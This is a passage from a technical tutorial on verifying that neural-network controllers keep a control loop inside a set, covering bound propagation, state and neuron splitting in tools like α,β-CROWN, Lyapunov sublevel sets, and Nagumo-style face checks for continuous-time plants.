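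For a large controller, the exact encoding may take too long to solve even as a test. Backward substitution gives a diagnosis with less computation. Each substitution replaces one nonlinear function with a line and leaves everything else exact. The difference between the linear bound and the true value at any state is therefore a sum with one term per relaxed function, where each term is the size of the function's coefficient times the gap between its line and its graph at that state. In the sine loop at x = 0, the second neuron contributes 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, the sine contributes 2 × 0.039 = 0.078, and the first neuron contributes nothing. The true value is 0, so these terms add up to the bound, 1.178.

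### Why a smaller set may not help

A smaller candidate set does not always pass the check, even though smaller ranges usually give tighter bounds. In the example loop, the best bound stays 10% above the limit however small the interval is.

If the plant is linear and the network has no biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums), scaling down the set does not make a failed relaxed check pass. Multiplying the state by a positive number r multiplies every pre-activation by r, so a neuron that is unstable on the original set stays unstable on every smaller copy. The pre-activation bounds, the triangles and the final bound all shrink in the same proportion as the limit, so the final bound still exceeds it.

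When neurons have biases, shrinking the set can make them stable. For example, a neuron with pre-activation x + 0.5 is unstable on [−1, 1] but on throughout [−0.4, 0.4]. If no neuron's pre-activation is zero at the equilibrium, all neurons are stable on a small enough set around it, and the relaxed check is then exact for a linear plant. But that set may be too small to be useful, and it may not be invariant even if the original set is.

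### Cutting the set into parts

One can split the set into parts instead of shrinking it, and bound the successors of each part separately. Splitting the example's interval at 0 makes both neurons stable on each half. On [0, 1] the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the closed loop maps x to exactly −0.2x and the successors fill [−0.2, 0]. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is off and the second is on, and the successors fill [0, 0.2]. Both ranges lie inside [−1, 1], so the set passes the check.

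To show that S is forward-invariant, it is enough that the parts together cover S and that the successors of each part lie in S. The successors need not stay in the part they started from. The half [0, 1] maps almost entirely into the other half, so a check that required its successors to stay in [0, 1] would fail.

A cut away from the point where the neurons switch can also work. Cutting at 0.5 leaves both neurons unstable on the wider part, [−1, 0.5], but their triangles are smaller. For the right-hand facet, the second neuron's upper line is now (0.5 − x)/1.5. At x = 0 it allows an output of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the bound falls from 1.1 to 2.2/3 ≈ 0.733. The bound for the left-hand facet is the same. Both neurons are stable on the narrower part, and the set passes. Any cut between −5/6 and 5/6 is enough.

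These figures assume that the program optimises the slopes. Under the common rule that sets a lower line's slope to 0 or 1, the left-hand bound on [−1, 0.5] is 1.2, and the check still fails.

With fixed rules, a smaller part can have a worse bound than the original set. On [−1, 1], the slope rule gives the first neuron's lower line a slope of 0, and the right-hand bound is 2.0. On [−0.99, 1], the upper pre-activation bound is slightly larger in magnitude than the lower one, so the slope becomes 1 and the right-hand bound rises to about 2.38. A bound on the whole set also holds on every part, so a program can keep the lower of the two.

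Splitting the set tightens all the relaxations at once, including the plant's enclosure. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that tighter input bounds make it easy to recompute tighter bounds at every layer. In the cubic loop, the interval can be split at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. On [0.5, 1], the controller and the linear term together contribute at most −0.1 and x³ is at most 1, so the sum is at most 0.9. On [0, 0.5], the bound is only 0.125. The negative parts are symmetric, so the set that failed with a bound of 1.2 now passes, even though the check on each part still treats x³ as an independent disturbance.

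With several state variables, one also has to choose which axis to cut. The simpler rule in the tutorial by Li and colleagues cuts the longest side of the box. The other uses the linear bound a·x + b and cuts the axis for which |a_j| times the side length is largest, since the bound varies most along that axis. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule, although they note that it doesn't always improve on the first.

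The second rule can fail completely when the slopes are already optimal. Suppose the example loop has another state variable x₂, also between −1 and 1, and its first component becomes

x₁⁺ = 2x₁ + π(x₁) + 0.1x₂.

The best linear bound for the right-hand facet is 1.1 + 0.1x₂. The coefficient of x₁ is zero, so the rule keeps cutting x₂. The top part always contains x₂ = 1, so its bound stays at 1.2. A single cut of x₁ at 0 would lower the bound to 0.3. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a strategy that can avoid this problem by estimating the new bounds for a cut along each axis and choosing the best.

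### Splitting neurons instead of states

Splitting a neuron creates two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so its triangle relaxation is unnecessary. A mixed-integer solver branches in the same way, but this method uses bound propagation instead of linear programs.

Each case also restricts the state. If the first neuron of the example is on, then x ≥ 0. Cutting a box along an axis leaves two boxes, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) names this simplicity as a main advantage of splitting inputs. The states for which a neuron deep in the network is on can have a much more complicated shape. Plain CROWN maximises its final linear bound over the whole original box, including states outside the case.

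*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses multipliers to account for the restriction, as for cutting planes. During backward substitution for an upper bound, it adds βz for each split neuron that is on and −βz for each one that is off, where z is the pre-activation and β ≥ 0. These terms are never negative at states in the case, so the bound remains valid there. If every β is zero, the bounds are the same as CROWN's.

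To see the effect, take the right-hand facet of the example and split the first neuron. If this neuron is on, its output is x, and the upper line for the second neuron gives

2x − 2.2x + 1.1(1 − x) = −1.3x + 1.1.

Over [−1, 1], this expression reaches 2.4 at x = −1, where the neuron is actually off. Adding βx with β = 1.3 cancels the x term and leaves 1.1, which is still above the limit because the second neuron still has its original triangle relaxation.

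The multipliers can also tighten the pre-activation bounds. The second neuron's pre-activation is −x, and adding βx with β = 1 gives an upper bound of 0, so this neuron is off whenever the first is on. The facet's objective is then −0.2x, and a multiplier of 0.2 reduces its bound to 0. The table compares the bounds for both cases.

| Method | First neuron on | First neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| No multipliers | 2.4 | 2.0 |
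| Multipliers in the final bound only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Multipliers in the pre-activation bounds too | 0 | 0.2 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same value as a linear program that includes the split constraints (the middle row). Tightening the pre-activation bounds as well can improve on that value, as in the last row. Optimising separate variables for every neuron's bounds would take a lot of computation in a large network, so Wang and colleagues share the variables among the neurons in each layer. As with the slopes, the optimisation can stop early without causing a false pass.

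Multipliers can also detect cases that contain no states. Suppose the controller had another neuron with pre-activation x − 0.5. This neuron can't be on while the first is off, since that would require both x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0. Adding β(x − 0.5) and −βx to the objective lowers it by 0.5β, so it falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN can't detect such contradictions in general and might keep splitting an empty case.

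### Choosing the next neuron

The order in which neurons are split affects how many splits a proof needs. In the example, splitting the second neuron first lowers the right-hand bound to 0.2 without any multipliers, because that neuron's upper line causes the looseness. For the left-hand facet, it is better to split the first neuron first.

Wang and colleagues use two common rules for choosing which neuron to split. *BaBSR* quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. *Filtered smart branching* (FSB) uses these estimates only to make a shortlist. It then runs bound propagation on both cases of each candidate split, and picks the neuron that improves the bound most.

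*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels of splits, because a good first split may seem to help little until a second one follows it. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, so the paper's version for α,β-CROWN does it only in the first five rounds, with 15 candidates each time, and then returns to FSB. Bad choices do the most harm near the start, because every later case inherits them.

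A good split should also make progress in both cases, since the proof needs both. For the verifier Marabou, Davis and colleagues score a split by how many further neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises 9 neurons in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises 5 in each scores about 2.3.

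On one hard problem, lookahead cut Marabou's time from 538 to 66 seconds. On an easy one, it raised the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of which went to lookahead. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead saved an average of 15% to 24% on problems that needed splitting, but the tool solved only two more problems within the time limit. Lookahead therefore helps little when a check nearly passes without splitting.

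In their paper on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues choose which neuron to split by looking at the state where the linear bound is worst. In their example, two unstable neurons have equal weights. The first has a pre-activation between −2 and 18, and the second between −4 and 4. The first has the wider range, but if the pre-activations at the worst state are 8 and 0, the upper lines exceed the true outputs by 1 and 2 respectively, so splitting the second neuron removes the larger error.

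Their score multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient, which gives the neuron's term in the sum that accounts for the looseness. They count only neurons whose upper line is in use, because the optimiser can reduce the lower line's error by adjusting its slope, without a split.

The results are mixed. On one image classifier, the rule needed 8 splits on average, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR and 6 for FSB, and it took the least time of the three. On another, it needed 52,884 splits, compared with 33,533 for BaBSR and 19,768 for FSB.

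The rule also doesn't help in the example loop. A linear bound over a box always has a worst state at a corner, here −1 or 1. Each neuron's upper line touches the ReLU's graph at both ends, so both gaps are zero and both neurons score 0. The looseness is in the middle, at x = 0. This is more likely to happen in small control problems, where some neurons depend on a single state variable, than in image classifiers with thousands of inputs.

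*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save time by splitting several neurons at once. Usually a verifier splits one neuron, computes new bounds, and splits another if the case is still undecided. The new method skips ahead along a chain of splits until it reaches a case that passes, then searches backwards for the earliest case in the chain that passes. This works best if bounds rarely get worse after a split. In the paper's tests with α,β-CROWN, at least 96.6% of splits left the bound no worse. The method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on image classifiers.

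### When splitting settles the question

Splitting neurons is complete if the plant is linear, the controller is a ReLU network and the method fully accounts for the split constraints. There are finitely many neurons, and once each is fixed as active or inactive, the loop is affine. The best multipliers then give the exact maximum for each case or show that the case is empty. If the candidate set isn't a box, its inequalities need multipliers too. Wang and colleagues prove completeness in this sense for β-CROWN. The result assumes unlimited time, so a practical run may still end with "unknown".

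With a nonlinear plant, fixing every neuron still leaves the error from the plant's enclosure. The tutorial mentions *GenBaB*, which splits the ranges of other nonlinear operations as well as neurons. *Closing the Loop* uses a similar idea for polyhedral enclosures. Its verifier, CLIPPER, can branch on either a neuron or an enclosure. It bounds each enclosure over a box by affine functions with adjustable slopes, and subdivides the enclosure's cells to tighten these bounds. A curved function does not become linear after any finite number of subdivisions, so this kind of splitting generally has no fixed end.

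Splitting the set into smaller parts has no preset stopping point either, but it also works for nonlinear plants if the relaxation error vanishes as the parts shrink. If every facet has a positive margin, all the parts will pass once they are small enough. If the set isn't invariant, the violating states fill a region of nonzero size, and a search that tests a state in every part will eventually find one. The procedure can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero, because the bound may then stay slightly above the limit on every part containing a state that reaches it exactly.

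Cutting the set takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. With n state variables, halving every side of a box produces 2^n smaller boxes, which is 4 for two variables but 4,096 for twelve. A second round of halving brings the totals to 16 and about 16.8 million. Cutting only the undecided parts can avoid much of this work, and according to the tutorial, a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once. But if the looseness of the relaxation depends on all twelve variables, faster hardware allows only a few more rounds of cuts.

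The work needed to split neurons depends instead on the number of unstable neurons. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a worst case of 2^N activation patterns for N ReLUs. With 20 state variables and 15 unstable neurons, there are at most 32,768 patterns, while halving each side of the box once gives over a million parts. With two state variables and 100 unstable neurons, cutting the set is usually better, because even 100 cuts along each axis give only about 10,000 parts.

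When there are few state variables, the worst-case number of activation patterns is often far too pessimistic. With two state variables and 100 neurons, all in the first layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. One hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so nearly all of the 2^100 patterns are empty. A method may spend nearly all its time on empty patterns unless it detects them early enough to skip most of them.

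Verification papers tend to split neurons because most of their test problems are image classifiers, which have many inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls splitting the input inefficient in high dimensions and splitting ReLUs far more efficient. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, however, reports that input splitting is highly effective for small problems with few inputs. Many control problems are small and have few inputs, so the tutorial by Li and colleagues splits the state box by default.

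If time runs out, the largest bound over the current parts is still a valid upper bound on the facet's maximum. One can pass just the undecided parts to a mixed-integer solver. Each of these parts usually has fewer unstable neurons than the whole set.

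## Candidate sets defined by a function

The candidate sets so far had flat sides. Designers often define a set instead by choosing a function V that assigns a number to every state and taking the states where V is at most some level ρ. This is called a *sublevel set* of V. If V is a quadratic function xᵀPx with P positive definite, its sublevel sets are ellipsoids. If V is a neural network, they can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces.

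Verifiers need a bounded region to work on, so the candidate set S usually contains only the states in some box B with V(x) ≤ ρ. It is forward-invariant if and only if every x in B satisfies one of two conditions:

- V(x) > ρ, or
- f(x) lies in B and V(f(x)) ≤ ρ.

The first condition exempts states outside S, and the second is the one-step condition for states inside S. The second must include B because S may touch the sides of the box, and a successor could then leave the box while V stays below ρ.

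Letting S touch the sides of B can make it larger. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give an example with two state variables, the closed loop f(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and B = [−1, 1]². The whole square is invariant, and setting ρ = 2 includes all of it. Earlier methods accepted only sublevel sets that fit entirely inside B. The largest of these is the unit disc, whose area is 21% smaller than the square's.

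### Settling one box at a time

Usually neither condition holds on all of B, because states in S violate the first and states far outside S often violate the second. A bound-propagation tool that accepts only boxes therefore treats S as it would a general polytope. It splits B into smaller boxes until, for each one, either the lower bound on V exceeds ρ or the bounds place every successor in S.

Take the cubic loop x⁺ = 2x + x³ + π(x) = −0.2x + x³, with V(x) = x², ρ = 1 and B = [−2, 2]. The candidate set is again [−1, 1]. The first cut, at 0, fixes both neurons, so only x³ still needs linear bounds. Repeated halving then settles the right half of B with six boxes:

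| Box | Smallest V(x) | Upper bound on V(f(x)) | Condition that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0.64 | Successor in S |
| [1, 1.0625] | 1 | 0.97 | Successor in S |
| [1.0625, 1.125] | 1.13 | 1.44 | V(x) > ρ |
| [1.125, 1.25] | 1.27 | 2.90 | V(x) > ρ |
| [1.25, 1.5] | 1.56 | 9.46 | V(x) > ρ |
| [1.5, 2] | 2.25 | 57.8 | V(x) > ρ |

The smallest boxes lie at the boundary of S. The box [1, 1.0625] contains x = 1, which belongs to S, so the second condition has to hold on the whole box, including states just outside S. It does, because the successors of all states up to about 1.067 still lie in S. If ρ were 1.2, there would be no such margin, because the boundary state √1.2 is its own successor and states just beyond it move outwards. The set would still be invariant, but the tool would never stop splitting the box around that state.

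The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to pass such conditions to the verifier. With n state variables, the condition "f(x) lies in B" consists of 2n inequalities. One can rewrite the whole query as 2n + 1 clauses, each stating that either V(x) > ρ or a particular inequality holds. Every clause must hold on all of B. The verifier bounds the two parts of a clause together but treats the clauses separately.

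### Staying in the set and decreasing at every step

Most papers on sublevel sets ask for more than invariance. They want V to be a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. A common form of the last requirement is

V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. In the tutorial's discrete-time query, this inequality takes the place of V(f(x)) ≤ ρ.

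Decrease implies invariance as long as successors stay in B, because V(x) ≤ ρ then gives V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ. It also implies that every trajectory from S converges to the equilibrium, which invariance alone does not guarantee. If a disturbance d of magnitude at most 0.05 is added to the example loop, so that x⁺ = −0.2x + d, the interval [−1, 1] is still invariant. But the decrease condition fails for V(x) = |x|, because the disturbance can move the state from 0 to 0.05, which raises V.

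To handle disturbances, the tutorial relaxes the condition to V(f(x, d)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d), where ψ(d) never exceeds ν. The set is then invariant if ν ≤ κρ. In the disturbed loop, taking ψ(d) = |d|, ν = 0.05 and κ = 0.8 certifies every interval [−ρ, ρ] with ρ ≥ 0.0625, and smaller intervals are not invariant.

Even without a disturbance, the decrease condition is hard to prove near the equilibrium. Both sides are zero at the equilibrium itself, so the largest value of V(f(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over S is at least zero, however good the controller is. Any looseness in the upper bound on this value can push the bound above zero.

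In the undisturbed example loop with V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the difference is 0.04x² − 0.9x² = −0.86x². Suppose a tool bounds the two squares separately on a box [0, s], using the secant 0.04sx as the upper bound on 0.04x² and a tangent as the lower bound on x². The tangent at 0 is zero everywhere, so the bound on the difference reaches 0.04s² at x = s. The tangent at any other point c equals −c² at x = 0, so the bound there is 0.9c². The bound is therefore positive somewhere in the box for every s > 0, and splitting never verifies the box next to the equilibrium.

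With V(x) = |x|, the difference on [0, s] is 0.2x − 0.9x = −0.7x, which is never positive, so the box passes the check. This requires a split exactly at the equilibrium, where both |x| and the controller's neurons switch. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule in α,β-CROWN to encourage such splits.

Another remedy is to allow a small tolerance, as the tutorial's code does by accepting a difference of up to 10⁻⁶. In the example with V(x) = x², a box [0, s] then passes once s is below 0.005. Invariance still follows if 10⁻⁶ ≤ κρ, because V(f(x)) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + 10⁻⁶. But the check now guarantees convergence only to the set where V(x) ≤ 10⁻⁶/κ, or 10⁻⁵ for κ = 0.1.

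Checking only invariance avoids the problem. At the equilibrium, V(f(x)) is 0 and the limit is ρ, so the bounds there can be quite loose.

### A network V in a mixed-integer program

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used mixed-integer programs to check the decrease condition when the controller, the plant model and V are all networks. They use leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs and need only one binary variable each, like ordinary ReLUs. Their function is

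V(x) = N(x) − N(x*) + ‖R(x − x*)‖₁,

where N is a network, x* is the equilibrium, and the last term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*). Without that term, V would probably be linear near x*, and so negative on one side of it. The matrix R has full column rank, which makes the term positive everywhere except at x*.

The program chains the controller and the plant model as before, then adds two copies of V, one for the state x and one for the successor x⁺. The copies share their weights but need separate binary variables, since a neuron may be on at x and off at x⁺. In the largest case, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the networks have 116 hidden neurons, counting both copies of V. Each absolute value adds another binary variable if its argument can change sign.

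To check invariance alone, one would maximise V(x⁺) subject to V(x) ≤ ρ and x in B, and run the facet tests for the sides of B under the same constraints. If V is a ReLU network, the program already contains a variable equal to V(x), so V(x) ≤ ρ is one more linear inequality, although Yang and colleagues write that mixed-integer solvers do not directly handle regions such as S, which V defines only implicitly.

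Dai and colleagues instead check the decrease condition on all of B, then set ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of B, which requires solving another mixed-integer program. One of Yang and colleagues' two objections is that this check requires a decrease even at states outside the final set. For their own planar quadrotor, a gradient search always found violations of this stronger condition during training.

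Second, the resulting set may not be invariant, because the check never requires successors to stay in B. In discrete time, a state could jump over the boundary of B to a point where V is low again. If f is continuous, this can't happen in the piece of the set around the equilibrium. The successors of that piece form a connected region that contains the equilibrium, and V stays below ρ throughout it, so the region can't cross the boundary of B. But when V is a network, the set may have a second piece inside B, and all the states in that piece could leave B in one step. Requiring f(x) to lie in B rules this out.

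The equality at the equilibrium also affects the exact method. A decrease is proved when the maximum is exactly 0, but solvers have limited precision, so Dai and colleagues accept values of around 10⁻⁶. They name the mixed-integer solver as the bottleneck. Their average times are for whole training runs, each with many checks, and range from 8.4 seconds for a pendulum to 65.7 hours for the large quadrotor. The quadrotor model was also fairly inaccurate. Simulations with the original equations sometimes showed V increasing, so the certificate holds only for the model.

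### What changes when V is quadratic

If V is quadratic, the constraint V(x) ≤ ρ is convex, and many mixed-integer solvers accept it. The objective is harder to handle, because V(x⁺) is then a convex function being maximised and can have several local maxima. Fixing whether each neuron is active leaves a nonconvex quadratic problem, rather than the linear program that remains when V is a ReLU network. The solver therefore has to split the ranges of continuous variables as well as branch on the binary ones.

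One can avoid the quadratic objective by enclosing the successors in a polytope. As in the facet test, the program maximises linear functions of x⁺ in several directions. Since V is convex, its largest value over the polytope occurs at a corner, so it is enough to evaluate V there. The check is sound but can reject an invariant set. Suppose S is the unit disc and the successors fill a disc of radius r. Eight evenly spaced directions give an octagon whose corners are 1.082r from the centre, so the check passes only if r is at most 0.924. With more state variables, the number of directions and corners needed grows quickly.

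Bound propagation can handle a quadratic V directly, but as with the plant's equations, the bounds depend on how V is written. For example, V(x) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is never negative, but on the square [−1, 1]², bounding the product x₁x₂ with McCormick bounds gives a lower bound on V of −1 at best. Writing the same function as (x₁ + x₂/2)² + 0.75x₂² leaves only squares and raises the lower bound to 0. Better lower bounds help the verifier discard boxes outside S sooner.

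### Searching for the largest level

Given V and a controller, Yang and colleagues look for the largest ρ that α,β-CROWN can certify. They start with an estimate from training. If the estimate passes, they multiply it by a fixed factor until a check fails, and if it fails, they divide by that factor until a check passes. They then *bisect* between the last passing and failing levels, testing the midpoint and replacing one end each time, until the gap is small enough.

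For the cubic loop with V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the decrease condition holds up to ρ ≈ 1.149. Starting from a passing level of 1 and a failing level of 1.2, the search tests 1.1 (passes), 1.15 (fails) and 1.125 (passes). The algorithm as printed returns the last midpoint, even if it failed. An implementation should return the largest level that passed.

Bisection works here because a decrease on one sublevel set implies a decrease on every smaller one. Invariance alone doesn't carry over to smaller sublevel sets. In the disturbed loop, [−1, 1] is invariant but [−0.05, 0.05] is not, since the state −0.05 can move to 0.06. Failure at one level doesn't rule out invariance at a higher one, so a search for invariant sets should test several levels.

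Yang and colleagues trained and verified controllers for five tasks. In two of them, the controller can't measure the full state, so a second network, the *observer*, estimates it. The check must then include the estimation error as part of the state, which doubles the number of variables for the pendulum. The check has eight variables for the quadrotor, which uses a lidar sensor to measure distances along six rays.

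| Task | State variables in the check | Controller and observer neurons | V | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | Network, 40 neurons | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking | 2 | 32 | Network, 40 neurons | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 40 | Quadratic | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 | Quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 32 | Quadratic | 8.9 hours |

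Verification time rises much more clearly with the number of state variables than with the number of neurons. The six-variable quadrotor has the smallest controller and a simple V, but it took about 120 times as long to verify as the pendulum. This is expected of a method that splits the state box.

They also ran their verifier on models trained with the code of Wu and colleagues (2023), whose verifier uses mixed-integer programming. On a pendulum, bound propagation took 11.3 seconds, mostly to start the program, and mixed-integer programming took 7.8. Bound propagation was slightly faster on path tracking (11.7 seconds against 13.3) and much faster on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole (129 against 448), and on a planar model of a vertical take-off aircraft (217 against 1,935).

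Neither of the times reported for the aircraft is for a complete certificate. A bug in the code of Wu and colleagues excluded every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in magnitude, instead of only the small box around the equilibrium where all the variables are. With six variables between −1 and 1, this removed about 47% of the volume. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the comparison fair. After the bug was fixed, the original code could no longer train a model for this aircraft.

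### Demanding a decrease only where it is easy to prove

Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, avoid the equilibrium in another way. They start with a small ellipsoid V(x) ≤ c₁ that standard stability analysis has already shown to be invariant and to lead to the equilibrium. To enlarge it to V(x) ≤ c₂, they check only the shell c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. Every state there must have its successor in the box and satisfy

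V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε

for a fixed ε > 0. The shell doesn't contain the equilibrium, so the condition can hold with a margin. In the undisturbed example loop with V(x) = x², c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 1, V falls by at least 0.0096 at each step from the shell, so ε = 0.009 leaves some room. A trajectory can't stay in the shell forever, because V would eventually fall below c₁.

They then repeat the step with a network W in place of V and two new levels, w₁ < w₂. In the shell between these levels, W must fall by at least ε. For states with W(x) ≤ w₁, the check requires only that x lie in the enlarged ellipsoid and that W(f(x)) ≤ w₂. The bound on W(f(x)) ensures only containment, and the proof of convergence relies on the ellipsoid. To prove invariance alone, one can drop the ellipsoid and the decrease condition and require W(f(x)) ≤ w₂ throughout the candidate set.

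The verifier treats disturbances as extra inputs, so it splits a box of states and disturbances. Serry and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for these checks. Including the disturbance lengthened verification by 13% for a model of two connected power generators and by 84% for a rod driven by a motor. In both cases, networks trained without the disturbance failed the check when it was included, while the ellipsoids still passed at reasonable sizes. The plants have only two or three state variables and no ReLU controller, so these times are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a neural control loop.

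## Continuous-time plants: checking the faces of a box

The equation of a continuous-time plant, dx/dt = f(x, v), gives the velocity of the state x under the control input v, so there is no next state for the facet test to maximise. Because the state moves continuously, it can leave a set only by crossing the boundary, so a continuous-time check has to examine only the boundary.

### Nagumo's condition

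Nagumo published the condition for invariance in 1942. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) states in geometric terms that a closed set is forward-invariant if and only if the velocity at every boundary point is directed into the set or along its boundary. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (Song, 2022) gives the version for polytopes, which requires H_i f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every row i and every state x in the set with H_i x = h_i. For a box, x_i must not increase on its upper face or decrease on its lower face.

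The theorem assumes that each starting state has only one trajectory, and it can fail without this assumption. For example, if dx/dt = √|x| and the set is x ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary is zero, so the condition holds there. But from x = 0 the state can either stay at 0 or follow x = t²/4 out of the set. Neither a smooth plant nor a ReLU controller, whose slopes are bounded, can cause this problem.

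In a small example, the plant is dx/dt = x + v on [−1, 1], and the two-neuron controller from the example loop computes v = −2.2x. The velocity is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 at x = 1 and −1 + 2.2 = 1.2 at x = −1. Both point inwards, so the interval is forward-invariant. Each face is a single point, so neither neuron is unstable there, and even interval arithmetic gives the exact velocity. But with n state variables, a face is a box with n − 1 dimensions, and neurons may still be unstable on it.

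### Bounding the velocity on a face

An *inclusion function* takes a box of states and returns an interval for each velocity component, containing every value that component takes on the box. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) builds one for the closed loop by combining bounds on the plant and the controller.

For the plant, they bound its *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Let the interval matrices J_x and J_v contain the derivatives with respect to the state and the input. For the controller, they use CROWN to find a matrix C and vectors d₁ and d₂ with Cx + d₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + d₂. The velocity then lies in

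(J_x + J_v C)x + J_v[d₁, d₂] + r,

where r contains the terms from the disturbance and from the state and input around which they expand f. The formula adds J_x and J_v C before multiplying by x, so the controller can cancel the plant's motion, just as in the relaxed check with the plant folded in.

With a nonlinear plant, the Jacobian varies with the state, so the check uses a range instead of a fixed matrix. If dx/dt = sin x + v, the derivative of sin x is cos x, which lies between 0.54 and 1 on [−1, 1]. With the control v = −2.2x, expanding around 0 bounds the velocity at x = 1 between −1.66 and −1.2, and the true value is −1.36.

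A box with n state variables has 2n faces, so the check takes 2n evaluations. The box is forward-invariant for all allowed disturbances if the lower bound on each variable's velocity is at least zero on the face at its lower limit, and the upper bound is at most zero on the face at its upper limit. A failed check is inconclusive unless the inclusion function is *minimal*, meaning that it returns the smallest possible intervals.

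Harapanahalli and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming can compute the minimal function when the plant is linear and the network's activations are piecewise linear. For an upper face, the program fixes x_i at its upper limit and maximises the i-th velocity component, subject to the exact encoding of the network. It needs one binary variable for each neuron that is unstable on that face. With 8 state variables and 200 hidden neurons, the check takes 16 programs, each with up to 200 binary variables and therefore up to 2^200 activation patterns. Harapanahalli and colleagues call this approach tractable for small networks but give no solve times.

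### Letting the faces move

The same bounds can produce a family of invariant boxes. The 2n limits of the box become the state of a new system, called the *embedding system*. Each lower limit moves at the lower bound on the velocity across its face, and each upper limit moves at the upper bound. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used such a system to enclose every state a loop can reach within a limited time. Computing this enclosure takes one simulation with twice as many state variables as the original loop.

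If the box passes the face check, its lower limits initially rise or stay still, and its upper limits initially fall or stay still. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that the limits never reverse direction if the inclusion function is *monotone*, which means that a smaller box never gets a wider interval. Under this condition, a box that starts inside another stays inside it as both evolve. Comparing the original box with itself a moment later therefore shows that it never expands. Every box along the way is forward-invariant, and every trajectory from the original box converges to the box to which the limits converge.

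In the example dx/dt = x + π(x), relaxing both neurons over [−1, 1] with equal upper and lower slopes gives

−2.2x − 1.1 ≤ π(x) ≤ −2.2x + 1.1.

The upper limit b then moves at velocity −1.2b + 1.1, which is −0.1 at b = 1. It converges to about 0.917, and the lower limit moves symmetrically. Recomputing the bounds as the interval shrinks replaces the constant 1.1 with 1.1b, so the velocity becomes −0.1b and the interval shrinks towards zero.

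Running the embedding system backwards enlarges the box for as long as the face check keeps passing. The simulation is approximate, but repeating the face check on each box prevents simulation errors from causing a false pass.

### Parallelotopes

For many mechanical systems, no box around the equilibrium is invariant under any controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = v, where x₁ is a position and x₂ a velocity. At the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]², the position increases at rate 1 regardless of the force v, so the state leaves the box.

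A change of coordinates can solve this. With v = −2x₁ − 3x₂, let y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂. Then dy₁/dt = −y₁ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂, so every box around the origin in the new coordinates is invariant. In the original coordinates, such a box is a parallelogram or, with more variables, a *parallelotope*.

For a general loop, Harapanahalli and colleagues choose an invertible matrix T and set y = Tx. They add a linear layer that converts y back to x at the front of the network, then check the faces of a box in y. They still bound the Jacobian in the original coordinates, because switching to y often complicates the plant's equations and loosens the interval bounds.

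The test case has two vehicles in a plane, a leader and a follower, with eight state variables for their positions and velocities. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. It was trained on 5.7 million data points to imitate a model predictive controller that drives to the origin while avoiding four circular obstacles. The follower uses a fixed formula based on its position and velocity relative to the leader. Each acceleration has a smooth limit of 20 and a disturbance of up to 0.005.

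T comes from linearising the closed loop near its equilibrium and choosing coordinates in which each variable decays independently. The first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds to verify, and a nested family of 93 took 40.28 seconds.

The first parallelotope keeps the leader within 0.06 of the equilibrium in each position coordinate, while the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away. The certificate shows that the vehicles stay close to the equilibrium once they are in the parallelotope, but not that they avoid the obstacles on the way there. The calculation used the group's numpy toolbox, which, according to Harapanahalli and colleagues, did not yet account for floating-point error.

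### Polytopes with more faces, and training until the check passes

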